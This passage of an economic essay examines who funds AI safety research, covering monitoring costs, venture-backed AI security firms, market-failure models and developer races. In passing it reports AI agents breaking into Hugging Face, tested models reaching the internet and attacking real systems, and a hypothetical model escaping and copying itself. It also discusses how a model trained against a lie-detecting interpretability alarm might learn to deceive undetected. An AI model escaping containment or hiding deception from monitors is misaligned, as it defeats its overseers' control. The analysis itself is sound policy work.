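In December 2023 Redwood published experiments on monitoring AI with other AI models, in which a weaker model looked for deliberately planted flaws in code written by a stronger one. Companies then used various kinds of monitoring, but OpenAI greatly tightened its own only in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and on 7 August an unreleased model did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber risk.

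OpenAI's new monitoring system covers its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. The company says it won't bill customers for this. Unlike a pilot plant, which a company pays for once, the monitor costs money for as long as it runs. If the work it covers used, hypothetically, $500 million of computing a year, the monitor would cost $100 million a year, more than Redwood's two-year grant is likely to total. A method that is cheap to invent can therefore be expensive to use. OpenAI could presumably have afforded the monitor earlier, but the break-in made it much harder to justify going without one.

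Tamper-resistant training has stalled. It is meant to stop people who download an open-weight model from removing its safeguards. In 2024 researchers published a version that they said could survive hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year another group found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, which could use such a method because it releases open-weight models, still listed tamper-resistant training as an unsolved problem and offered credits to people who would work on it.

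Testing exposed that version's weakness, so more money for testing would not have fixed it. Someone may still find a better version, but for now the method has stalled because it doesn't work well enough, not because nobody will fund the next stage.

These cases are easy to trace because the methods became famous or a company still wants them. Outsiders may face something closer to a valley of death. A university group could show that its method works on a small open-weight model, then need a frontier company to try it on a commercial one. If the company's engineers are busy, the test doesn't happen. It's hard to say how common this is, because nobody keeps a list of methods that companies never tried. The test would take some of the company's computing and a few weeks of its engineers' time. Even if a public fund paid for both, it might still need the company's permission.

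### Money for AI companies

High costs have done little to deter investors from buying shares in the companies that build frontier AI. In November 2026, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public and another $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies that bought shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It had already raised $65 billion in May.

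OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed around the end of March, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In November it received another $11 billion, according to the unnamed source in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Together these deals total about $316 billion, or 170 times what the 13 safety funders expect to give in 2026.

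These companies have enormous costs, and nobody knows how much they will earn. If cost and uncertainty were enough to deter investors, the companies could not have raised this money. Small safety projects often cost less than a used car and take a few months, yet they mostly depend on donors. Even if the projects cost less, investors would still have nothing to own.

OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2019 its research was becoming too expensive for donors, so it created a company that could take money from private investors, who were willing to invest because they could expect a share of future profits.

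This comparison has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic are the winners, and plenty of AI start-ups that investors turned down may have been just as promising at first. Both companies now have large revenues, so today's investors face less uncertainty than the early ones did. Some investors also had special reasons to invest. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

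AI companies and safety research also involve different kinds of uncertainty. An investor in OpenAI can watch its sales every quarter and sell the shares if sales disappoint, but someone who funds research on controlling a future superhuman AI may never find out whether it helped. Investors' enthusiasm for AI companies therefore doesn't prove that they would accept this second kind of uncertainty, even if safety research could make them money.

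A more informative comparison would be between two safety projects with similar costs, one with a likely customer and one without. Monitoring and theory fit this fairly well, since a few salaried people with modest computing resources can start either. Specialist firms sell monitoring tools to companies, while theorists mostly depend on universities and donors. The match isn't perfect, because a monitor is much easier to test than a theory about machines that don't exist yet.

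## Who gains from a safety result, and who would pay for it?

Companies pay for safety research when it improves their products or protects their customers. Other safety research mainly protects people who aren't customers, and nobody can earn much from it, even if it is quick and certain to work. Better access to capital can help a fusion or steel company reach its customers, but it can't create demand for this kind of safety research.

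### What a safety researcher could sell

Suppose a theorist proves that AI systems of a certain design would always let people switch them off. Once the proof is public, anyone can use it without paying. A company that builds a monitor can run it on its own servers, charge by the month and cut off customers who stop paying. Most safety research falls somewhere between these extremes:

| Kind of research | Can the producer keep others from using it? | Would customers pay for it? | Does it improve the product? |
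|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | For a while, through secrecy | Yes, if it makes the model more useful to them | Often |
| Interpretability | Rarely, because researchers usually publish | A few might, to learn why a model makes mistakes | Perhaps in future |
| Evaluations | They can keep the test private, but everyone benefits if it keeps a dangerous model off the market | For tests of reliability, but hardly for tests of whether a model helps make weapons | Indirectly, by showing what to fix |
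| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, if it protects their own money or data | Usually, though it can also block harmless requests |
| Theory | No, once it is published | No | Hardly ever |

A company can protect a training method by keeping it secret, since it doesn't have to explain how it trained its model. But researchers change jobs, and in AI they often post their papers online. Blomquist and colleagues expect that intellectual property rights can restrict new interpretability and robustness methods only until the whole field learns from them.

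A firm that evaluates AI models can keep its test questions secret, and it often should, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass. But the firm can't charge everyone who benefits from its tests. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer holds the model back, everybody is safer, including people who have never heard of the test.

A tool can have buyers for one use but not for another. A business will pay for a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting company files. It has much less reason to pay for one that checks whether a developer's unreleased model is trying to escape, although the software might be almost identical. The only likely buyer for the second use is the developer, which may prefer not to slow down its own research.

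### Copying and missing demand

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. In *A tale of two market failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2005) call clean technology "doubly underprovided by markets", for two separate reasons. First, a factory doesn't pay for the harm its smoke does to the neighbours, so it has little reason to buy a device that removes the smoke. Second, anyone who invents such a device has to worry that rivals will learn from it.

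Safety research can suffer from both spillovers and missing demand. Rivals can copy what a company paid for, and the people the research protects never buy anything, so nobody pays for their protection.

A made-up example shows why it matters which problem we have. Five developers sell models that criminals can use to break into hospitals' computers. One developer could spend $10 million on a method that prevents this. What the method is worth to that developer depends on whether rivals can copy it and on who pays for the break-ins:

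| | Rivals can copy the method | Rivals need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals bear the cost of break-ins | $0 | $0 |
| Break-ins cost each developer $4 million | $4 million | Up to $20 million |

An inventor earns nothing from a patent alone, because rivals have no reason to buy a licence. Making developers pay for break-ins gives them a reason to want the research, but an inventor that can't charge its rivals saves only its own $4 million, so each developer would rather wait for another to do the work. The research pays for itself only if developers pay for break-ins and the inventor can charge its four rivals.

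*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts more weight on the ordinary economics of research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suspects that companies do too little exploratory safety research because they must pay for it up front and others can use the results. A new method costs the same to invent however many companies use it, but when more companies share a market, each has fewer sales from which to recover that cost. Companies have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback extensively, but some experts think much more capable AI will need entirely new methods, perhaps with mathematical guarantees of safety. Research into such methods looks a lot like the basic science Nelson wrote about in 1959.

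Spillovers explain much of the underfunding, especially for training methods and interpretability, where the results would be valuable to other developers. But they can't explain why a company would decline to develop something that it could patent and that no rival could copy, so safety research needs an explanation of its own. Trout also treats harm to people who aren't customers as a separate problem from spillovers.

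A useful test is whether a perfect patent would make a result profitable. A better way to stop chatbots from making things up would probably pass, but a proof about how to switch off a future superhuman AI would not, unless developers had some other reason to use the proof.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause has limits too. Jaffe and colleagues doubt that a market would supply the technology needed against a climate catastrophe even if pollution were priced correctly. The difficulty is greater if AI might kill everyone, because no fine could be collected afterwards.

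### The $100 million project with a smaller captured share

The $100 million project that illustrated the case for deep-tech subsidies had a 20% chance of creating $2 billion of value in ten years, and the firm captured half of that value. If we cut the captured share to 1% and leave everything else alone, the firm's expected payoff is:

20% × 1% × $2 billion = $4 million

The firm would lose $96 million on average even if investors wanted only their money back. If they wanted a 5% annual return, the payoff would be worth about $2.5 million today, and the firm would need to capture about 41% of the value to break even.

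The project would lose money even if success were certain and the payoff immediate, because the firm would spend $100 million to get $20 million. An early $10 million experiment that stopped the project 80% of the time would cut average spending to $28 million, but that is still seven times the expected payoff.

If the same result cost only $2 million, a firm using its own money would go ahead even if it captured just 1% of the value. Some safety projects are that cheap, so a small captured share doesn't always rule out private funding. But a theorist who captures nothing can't recover even a year's salary.

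The project still deserves a grant because its benefit to society is unchanged, at $246 million in present value. In the original example, the government paid $51 million and investors paid the other $49 million because they expected to earn it back. Now investors who demand a 15% annual return would pay about $1 million, and the government would have to pay the other $99 million.

The original grant was meant to fund work until it could earn revenue. With a captured share of 1%, there is hardly any revenue to earn, so the government is buying the result itself, much as it buys a flood barrier. It also can't expect a successful first stage to attract investors for the next one. Jaffe and colleagues similarly favour subsidising companies that see some chance of profit, because companies may know better than officials what will sell. They see a case for research in public laboratories or under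 direct contracts where companies would see no profit.

Nobody has measured the captured share for safety research, and 1% is only an illustration. For a training method that makes a chatbot more helpful, the share could be as high as it is for other software.

### Safety that customers want

AI companies have good commercial reasons to fund some safety research. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the usual ones in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers will pay less for a product they know to be unsafe, accidents damage a company's reputation, and victims can sue. A company that behaves badly may also bring regulation on itself.

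AI companies don't need donors to persuade them to try to stop chatbots from stating falsehoods as fact. Trout points out that businesses are slow to use unreliable AI for important work, such as a bank's core activities, so the company that solved this problem would gain a big advantage over its rivals.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of making an AI system safe. The tax can be small or even negative if only safe systems sell. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed, so making the car safer also makes it a better product.

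Anthropic alone may well spend more than $500 million a year on computing for safety work, which is a serious objection to the idea that safety research lacks buyers. Companies also employ people who care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, study a worst case by assuming that companies care only about profit. They warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling if people in the industry start to believe it.

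But customers have to be able to tell whether a product is safe. Passengers can't inspect an aeroplane's software, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complicated AI systems to have the same difficulty. Customers also have less reason to care about safety when somebody else would get hurt. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars.

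Some customers want less safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The customer pays for an image that harms someone else, and would probably pay more for a model without a safeguard against making it.

Trout sorts accidents by whether they harm customers or outsiders, and whether they are small and frequent or rare and catastrophic. Markets should deal best with frequent accidents that hurt customers, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and worst with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout imagines a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has used this model, so none can complain about it or switch to a competitor.

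Some survey evidence suggests that companies neglect rare disasters. Trout cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research included more ordinary problems, such as biased decisions, that share stayed about the same, but fewer people chose "much more". This fits Trout's view, but the difference in wording was small, and the survey measures only what experts think.

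### One AI provider and its business customers

A developer may invest too little in safety even when the people harmed are customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that build it into their services. The businesses might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When this happens, the agencies lose money but the provider doesn't.

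The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits all the agencies.
2. Each agency separately negotiates a fee for using the AI.
3. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, which benefits only that agency.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

The provider earns something from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it doesn't get the full benefit. Suppose that extra training would cost $7 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the provider can raise its fees by about half of what the agencies save, or $5 million in total. So it doesn't do the training, although the agencies could pay the full $7 million between them and still be $3 million better off.

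Agencies don't do this, because each one negotiates alone, after the provider has made its decision. An agency that offered to pay more in advance would mostly help its competitors. The provider is in a similar position to the deep-tech start-up in Arora and colleagues' model, which has already spent its research money by the time it negotiates a sale.

The agencies' own training has the opposite problem. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. Part of its gain is their loss, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With enough similar competitors, they can even spend more than would maximise profits and consumers' benefits combined. But Tsoy's main measure of those benefits leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so this doesn't mean the agencies are too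 careful from society's point of view.

Tsoy's results depend on the businesses losing money when the AI fails. If accidents cost them nothing, nobody in the model would pay for any extra safety training. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only lesser errors that become rarer with more training data. It explains well why a provider might do too little about bad legal advice, but we can't use it to estimate how much a provider would spend to stop an AI from escaping.

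### When safety work makes AI more powerful

Safety work has a capability spillover if it also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a very large spillover, which is a big part of why companies paid for it.

Capability spillovers create two problems for donors. If a project would clearly improve a company's product, the company might have paid for it anyway, in which case the donor's money achieves little. If the company wouldn't have paid, the donor may have helped AI advance faster, which many safety donors worry about. Research without capability spillovers avoids both problems, but companies have the least reason to fund it.

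Avoiding capability spillovers altogether would be a mistake. A company is more likely to use a safety method that improves its product than one that makes it slower or more expensive. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may require advanced AI to carry out. A donor who refused to fund anything a company might also find useful could end up with methods that no company uses.

It's also hard for outsiders to tell safety research from other AI research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan notes that a cloud company can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or answering users' questions. It's much harder to see whether the training is meant to make the model safer. If a government told companies to use a fixed share of their computing for safety, they would have a reason to relabel existing work as safety research.

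### Competition between developers

An AI catastrophe would also ruin the company that caused it, so developers seem to have a strong reason to prevent one. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public. If there were a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company, research that lowered the chance to 0.9% would be worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders.

That is a tiny part of what the research would be worth to everyone else. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Lowering the risk by the same amount would be worth $3.4 trillion to them, and the shareholders' gain is about 0.04% of that. A captured share of 1% therefore seems too high for research on preventing extinction.

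Anthropic's shareholders also can't protect their $1.5 trillion by making only Anthropic careful, because a competitor might cause the catastrophe. And if Anthropic spends longer on testing, it may lose customers to that competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off between safety and speed, and says there is little evidence on how well developers' shared voluntary measures work in the long run. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous expert predicts that competition will push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".

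In Tsoy's model, competition makes the travel agencies more careful because their own mistakes cost them money. Competition is more dangerous when companies can win customers by being fast and the harm falls on everyone.

Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the market but can make its system harder to keep safe. A disaster hurts all the developers, whoever causes it.

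In this model, cheaper computing can make a disaster more likely. Suppose that doubling the computing used for safety raises the odds against a disaster by about 41%, but doubling the computing used for performance lowers them by about 41%. If cheaper computing leads a developer to double both, the odds are multiplied by 1.41 × 0.59, or about 0.83, and a 10% risk of disaster becomes almost 12%.

This matters for the comparison with deep tech because easier access to capital would give developers cheaper computing, among other things. When it is easier for safety to keep up with performance, cheaper computing instead makes the developers in the model safer.

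*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies. The race starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains by finishing before the others, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. A company deciding whether to speed up therefore counts only its own share of the added danger, about a third of the total for the group.

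In the model, the three companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all follow the speed rule that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%, because safety researchers have more time to learn. Without a limit on speed, requiring every company to put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to about 54%.

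The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and aren't forecasts. Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at that speed, so the model can't show that real companies race this hard. But it does give a reason to doubt that funding safety research can make up for a race that leaves little time to use the results.

Being able to keep results private encourages companies to do safety research, but it also gives them a reason to race. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow down to the speed of the common rule. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

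Askell and colleagues are less sure that developers gain much from being first. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research for free. If these advantages are large enough, developers have less reason to cut corners.

AI developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, American nuclear companies realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They set up an institute that inspects plants, does research and puts pressure on bad performers. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. But the companies acted only after a serious accident, and a government regulator could take away their licences.

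AI companies have made a weaker start. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects development to continue at the same pace.

### Competition between countries

A low risk of catastrophe is a global public good, because people in every country benefit whether or not their government paid for the research. Each government may therefore be tempted to let the others pay.

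A large country can still have good reason to pay alone. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if the benefits of the $100 million project were spread evenly, Americans would get about $10 million of the $246 million, and their government would refuse to fund it alone. But it should fund any $100 million project worth more than $2.5 billion to the world.

Research on extinction risk could easily pass that test. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economists' term "privileged group" for countries that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Free-riding between countries is therefore a poor excuse for a large, rich country to spend very little.

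Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may regulate AI too lightly because they want their own companies to win. Capability spillovers add to the problem. A country might be glad to share a method that only prevents accidents, but sharing one that also makes AI more powerful could help a rival's economy or army. Blomquist and colleagues expect some governments to keep such methods secret for this reason, even though everyone would be safer if they shared them.

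Governments can act before there is a worldwide agreement. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear and aviation safety began with national rules and only later became international. They also worry that if people call AI safety everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that build the most advanced systems will feel less responsible for it.

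## What kinds of safety work has venture capital funded?

Venture investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that test AI models, guard them in use or study how they work inside. These companies sell to AI developers and to businesses that use AI. Theoretical safety research costs far less but seems to have attracted hardly any venture capital, because nobody would buy the results. A shortage of buyers therefore explains investors' choices much better than a shortage of capital does.

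### Tests for AI developers

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees, gives AI developers a closed environment where they can see how a model behaves in extreme situations. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a funding round that would value the company at $1.5 billion, though the round wasn't final. Irregular had announced $80 million in funding from Sequoia Capital and others a year earlier.

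Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that another testing company, Alice, raised $140 million at a disputed valuation. Alice works for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, attacking models to find their faults. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, which also sells this kind of testing, along with tools for blocking attacks.

Some of this work clearly counts as safety research. But the customers decide which tests to order, and a testing firm can hardly afford to lose a customer because so few companies build frontier models.

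### Protection for businesses

Far more companies use AI than build it, so investors can hope for a much bigger market in protecting the companies that use it. HiddenLayer raised $100 million, partly to secure AI coding agents while they work (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Straiker, which finds, tests and protects the agents its customers already use, raised $64 million (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*).

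HiddenLayer, Straiker, Alice and the interpretability company Goodfire raised a combined $454 million in 2026. That is about a quarter of what the 13 main safety funders expected to give that year, although the companies will spend some of the money on sales staff and ordinary engineering.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which raised $15 million in 2025, sets a standard for AI agents, checks agents against it and insures businesses that use them. An insurer has good reason to study accidents that lead to many claims, but much less reason to study catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount on that policy whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion.

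Larger technology and security companies have bought several start-ups that protect AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. According to a September 2026 headline in Globes, Upwind bought Aegis, an Israeli AI security start-up.

These purchases give investors an exit, but a fund that owned a fifth of a company sold for $180 million would get only $36 million. The $100 million fund in the earlier example needed $280 million from its one big success. A fund like that has to look for companies that could grow much larger, which favours products for ordinary businesses over specialised tests for a few AI developers.

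### Goodfire's bet on interpretability

Goodfire is the most surprising case, because interpretability is closer to basic science and has few obvious customers. Menlo Ventures led its $50 million round in 2025, and Anthropic took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Less than a year later, B Capital led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

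Goodfire offers customers a way to understand and edit their models. This is difficult because tens of thousands of artificial neurons can contribute to a single answer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

Investors who want to triple their money need Goodfire to be worth about $3.75 billion, ignoring any new shares it issues. If buyers would pay ten times annual sales, which is only a guess, that requires sales of $375 million a year. Goodfire is unlikely to earn that much by explaining models to researchers concerned about safety, so it needs to sell something that many AI developers or other businesses find useful.

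### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence raised money to build AI that surpasses people, although it sounds like the biggest safety start-up. It planned to sell nothing until it had built that AI. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-founded the company in June 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

Its researchers may do a lot of safety work, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic do, but its investors are buying a share of a very powerful AI. Counting the $3 billion as safety funding would make venture capital look like a larger source of safety funding than all 13 safety funders combined. The company's fundraising does show that some investors will wait years for a product if the possible payoff is large enough.

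### Too little capital or too few buyers?

If capital were the main problem, investors would avoid safety projects that are expensive or hard to judge and pay for the cheap ones. Instead they gave Goodfire $150 million, while theorists, who may need only a salary, still depend on universities and donors. Sorting examples by the five kinds of safety research makes this easier to see:

| Kind of research | What investors have funded | What donors or governments have funded |
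|---|---|---|
| Training methods | AI developers, which do this work as part of their business | Resolution, $160 million for alignment research |
| Interpretability | Goodfire, $150 million in 2026 | AI Forge, about $1.5 million per university project |
| Evaluations | Alice, $140 million in 2026 | METR, which relies on donations |
| Monitoring | HiddenLayer, $100 million in 2026 | Redwood, more than $70 million over two years |
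| Theory | No clear example | The Corrigibility Research Fund, $132,000 for eight applicants |

Even within one kind of research, investors and donors tend to fund different things. Venture-backed HiddenLayer protects agents that businesses use, while donor-funded Redwood studies how to control a model that may be working against its developer. Goodfire's customers want to improve particular models, whereas a university group is more likely to publish its methods for everyone and has nothing to sell afterwards.

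Venture capital has therefore paid for little or no work on theory such as corrigibility, on tests that protect the public rather than the customer, or on ways to control an AI that is smarter than its overseers. A company could sell these control methods to AI developers, but there are few developers, and they can do the research themselves.

Cyber defence is a useful comparison because it needs many of the same skills as safety testing. Method Security builds AI tools that test a company's defences the way an attacker would. Elad Gil and Thrive Capital led its $140 million funding round, which valued it at $1.4 billion (Stanciuc, *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*, 2026). Armadin, another AI security start-up, was valued at more than $2.5 billion in its latest round (Business Standard, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026). The same article describes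 large investments in other young companies that defend against AI-driven attacks.

Method's customers pay to protect themselves. An evaluator who measures whether a new model could help criminals break into hospitals might use similar tools and cost no more to employ, but the hospitals won't pay for the evaluation.

This evidence may miss a financing gap among very young safety companies, because start-ups rarely announce that they failed to raise money. High valuations also show only that investors expect the companies to find buyers. Investors in clean energy expected buyers too, and they lost more than half of their money. If the same happens with AI security companies, venture capital will have funded some safety work because investors overestimated demand.

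### Investors who want safer AI

Some venture funds choose companies partly for their effect on safety. Juniper Ventures, for example, looks for companies that make AI safe and secure. It invested in Goodfire before the 2026 round and again during it, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026). Ordinary venture firms, such as Lightspeed and Menlo, also took part in that round, so Goodfire might well have raised the money without Juniper. A safety-minded investor probably makes more difference earlier, when a company has fewer investors to choose from and hasn't decided what to sell.

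Halcyon Futures makes both grants and investments. Manifund reports that Halcyon gives new nonprofits up to $3 million and usually invests up to $5 million in a company. Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which later raised $500 million, though some of these founders would surely have found money without its help. Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, also gives grants to projects that don't suit venture capital. Their grants suggest that even investors who care about safety can't expect a return on all the work they want done.

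A donor can sensibly invest in a company that ordinary investors would refuse. Suppose a safety company needs $10 million and will return only $6 million on average. An ordinary investor would expect to lose $4 million. A donor who was willing to grant the company $10 million can buy shares instead, fund the same research, and expect to get $6 million back for other good causes. But the donor's money adds little if ordinary investors would have funded the company anyway.

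Coefficient Giving has started to make such investments, although it still mainly makes grants. It gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. In the example, the $6 million would buy nets, so Coefficient would have $10 million less for AI safety, but charity as a whole would be only $4 million worse off.

Coefficient invests in companies because some of the most important AI safety work happens there, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If it kept its shares in a testing company while funding research that recommended compulsory testing, critics could reasonably suspect that it wanted the company to make money. Giving the shares away removes that motive, though Coefficient's staff may still want a company they chose to succeed.

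The policy applies "by default", so it allows exceptions. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth, and the malaria charity has told its donors not to expect cash from the shares for some time.

### Programmes for founders

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) uses the language of venture capital in its call for founders. It offers "pre-seed" money of up to $2 million, "seed" money of up to $20 million and larger sums for organisations that are ready to grow. However, it invites founders to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which isn't how a venture fund would usually describe a market. Founders who solve such a problem may still have no buyer for the solution.

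BlueDot funds people at an earlier stage. Its seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 can sometimes go to for-profit companies. It also runs a five-day incubator that offers up to $200,000 to founders whose plans it likes. The 50 people who have taken part so far have raised more than $10 million from other sources.

In October 2026 BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First, which invests in new founders, announced a joint programme called Fulcrum. It starts with a seven-day challenge, and people who finish can be considered for a grant from BlueDot or an investment from Entrepreneurs First. Offering both seems sensible, because many founders won't know at first whether their idea has customers.

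Charities can find it awkward to fund companies. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing managers said it closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profits and work close to policy. A safety company too small for a venture fund may therefore struggle to get a grant too, in which case a shortage of capital would be part of the problem.

### Should safety researchers start companies?

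Supporters of for-profit safety work hope that AI developers will use the work they pay for. A university group with a new method may wait months for a developer to try it, while a supplier works with the developer from the start. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company was testing the leading developers' models and also helping the developers train them to be safer.

Companies can also grow quickly. Goodfire's second large round was three times the size of the one before. Donors can now match that round, since Resolution's grant was slightly larger, but they can't do so for every organization. A company with enough paying customers can keep going after its original backers lose interest.

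Shares make it easier to hire people who could earn a fortune at an AI developer. An employee with 0.2% of a company worth $1.25 billion owns $2.5 million on paper. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so it has to compete on salary or persuade people to accept less.

The main worry is that a safety company will shift its work towards whatever sells. Goodfire now emphasises using interpretability to design models as well as to inspect them. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, an unofficial source, describes a debate among safety researchers over whether this makes interpretability less useful as an independent check.

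Suppose researchers find an internal pattern that appears when a model is about to lie, which they can use as an alarm. If a developer instead trains the model to avoid the pattern, the model may become honest, or it may learn to lie without producing the pattern. The alarm would be silent in both cases. The developer could reduce this danger by training with some alarms and keeping others only for testing, but it would have to resist training with the best ones.

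Goodfire may be following its original plan rather than drifting, though. When it announced its $50 million round in 2025, it was already talking about reshaping how models are "understood and designed." Better control over training could also make models safer. Still, a company that needs hundreds of millions of dollars in sales has a strong reason to help developers build better models, even when donors would have preferred it to study how those models might deceive people.

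Conflicts of interest are easier to document. In 2026, models that Irregular was testing for four developers reached the internet and broke into real computer systems. Irregular had misconfigured an internet connection, and a setting in its customers' software contributed. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access.

Irregular told all four developers about the incidents in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The developers then announced the incidents separately, and Google went last, in September. Irregular had already told Google when a reporter asked on 7 August whether any customers were affected besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the only three that had come forward. Irregular declined to say, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

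Irregular may have had a duty to keep its customers' secrets, and announcing a security problem too early can help attackers. But the public needed to know how many models had escaped, and Irregular, which knew, depended on the developers for its income. A nonprofit that takes no payment from them would have less to lose by speaking publicly, though it might still have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access.

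The incidents don't seem to have hurt Irregular's business. Nevo said the bad publicity had done no damage, and investors were discussing the $1.5 billion valuation within weeks. Customers may have decided that one wrong setting didn't outweigh years of useful work. But the customers were partly responsible for the incidents, and most of the harm fell on outsiders, so they had less reason than the public to look for a more careful tester.

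## What has government money for safety research paid for?

Governments have mostly paid for safety research that anyone can use, and few of the projects look likely to lead to sales. Britain, which has the clearest record, runs its own testing institute and gives grants to mathematicians and economists whose work has no obvious buyer. These sums are small compared with the rest of its AI budget, and nobody seems to have measured what the money achieved.

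### A tester that taxpayers fund

Irregular depends on income from the developers whose models it tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models, but taxpayers fund it, so it can publish unfavorable results without losing a customer.

AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26. The government planned to give it £60 million a year for the next four years to "maintain current operations", according to a spending plan from the science department that ran it (DSIT, 2025). That is less than £1 a year for each person in Britain. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

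An AI Security Institute study of hacking skills found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as the leading companies' closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Every government can use this finding to estimate roughly how long it has before criminals can download models as capable as today's best closed ones, but the finding is a public good and would be hard to sell.

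Funding doesn't guarantee AISI access to models, though. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI wouldn't get to test new models from either company before release. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI can still test models once they are on sale, but that is too late to advise against releasing them.

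### The Alignment Project

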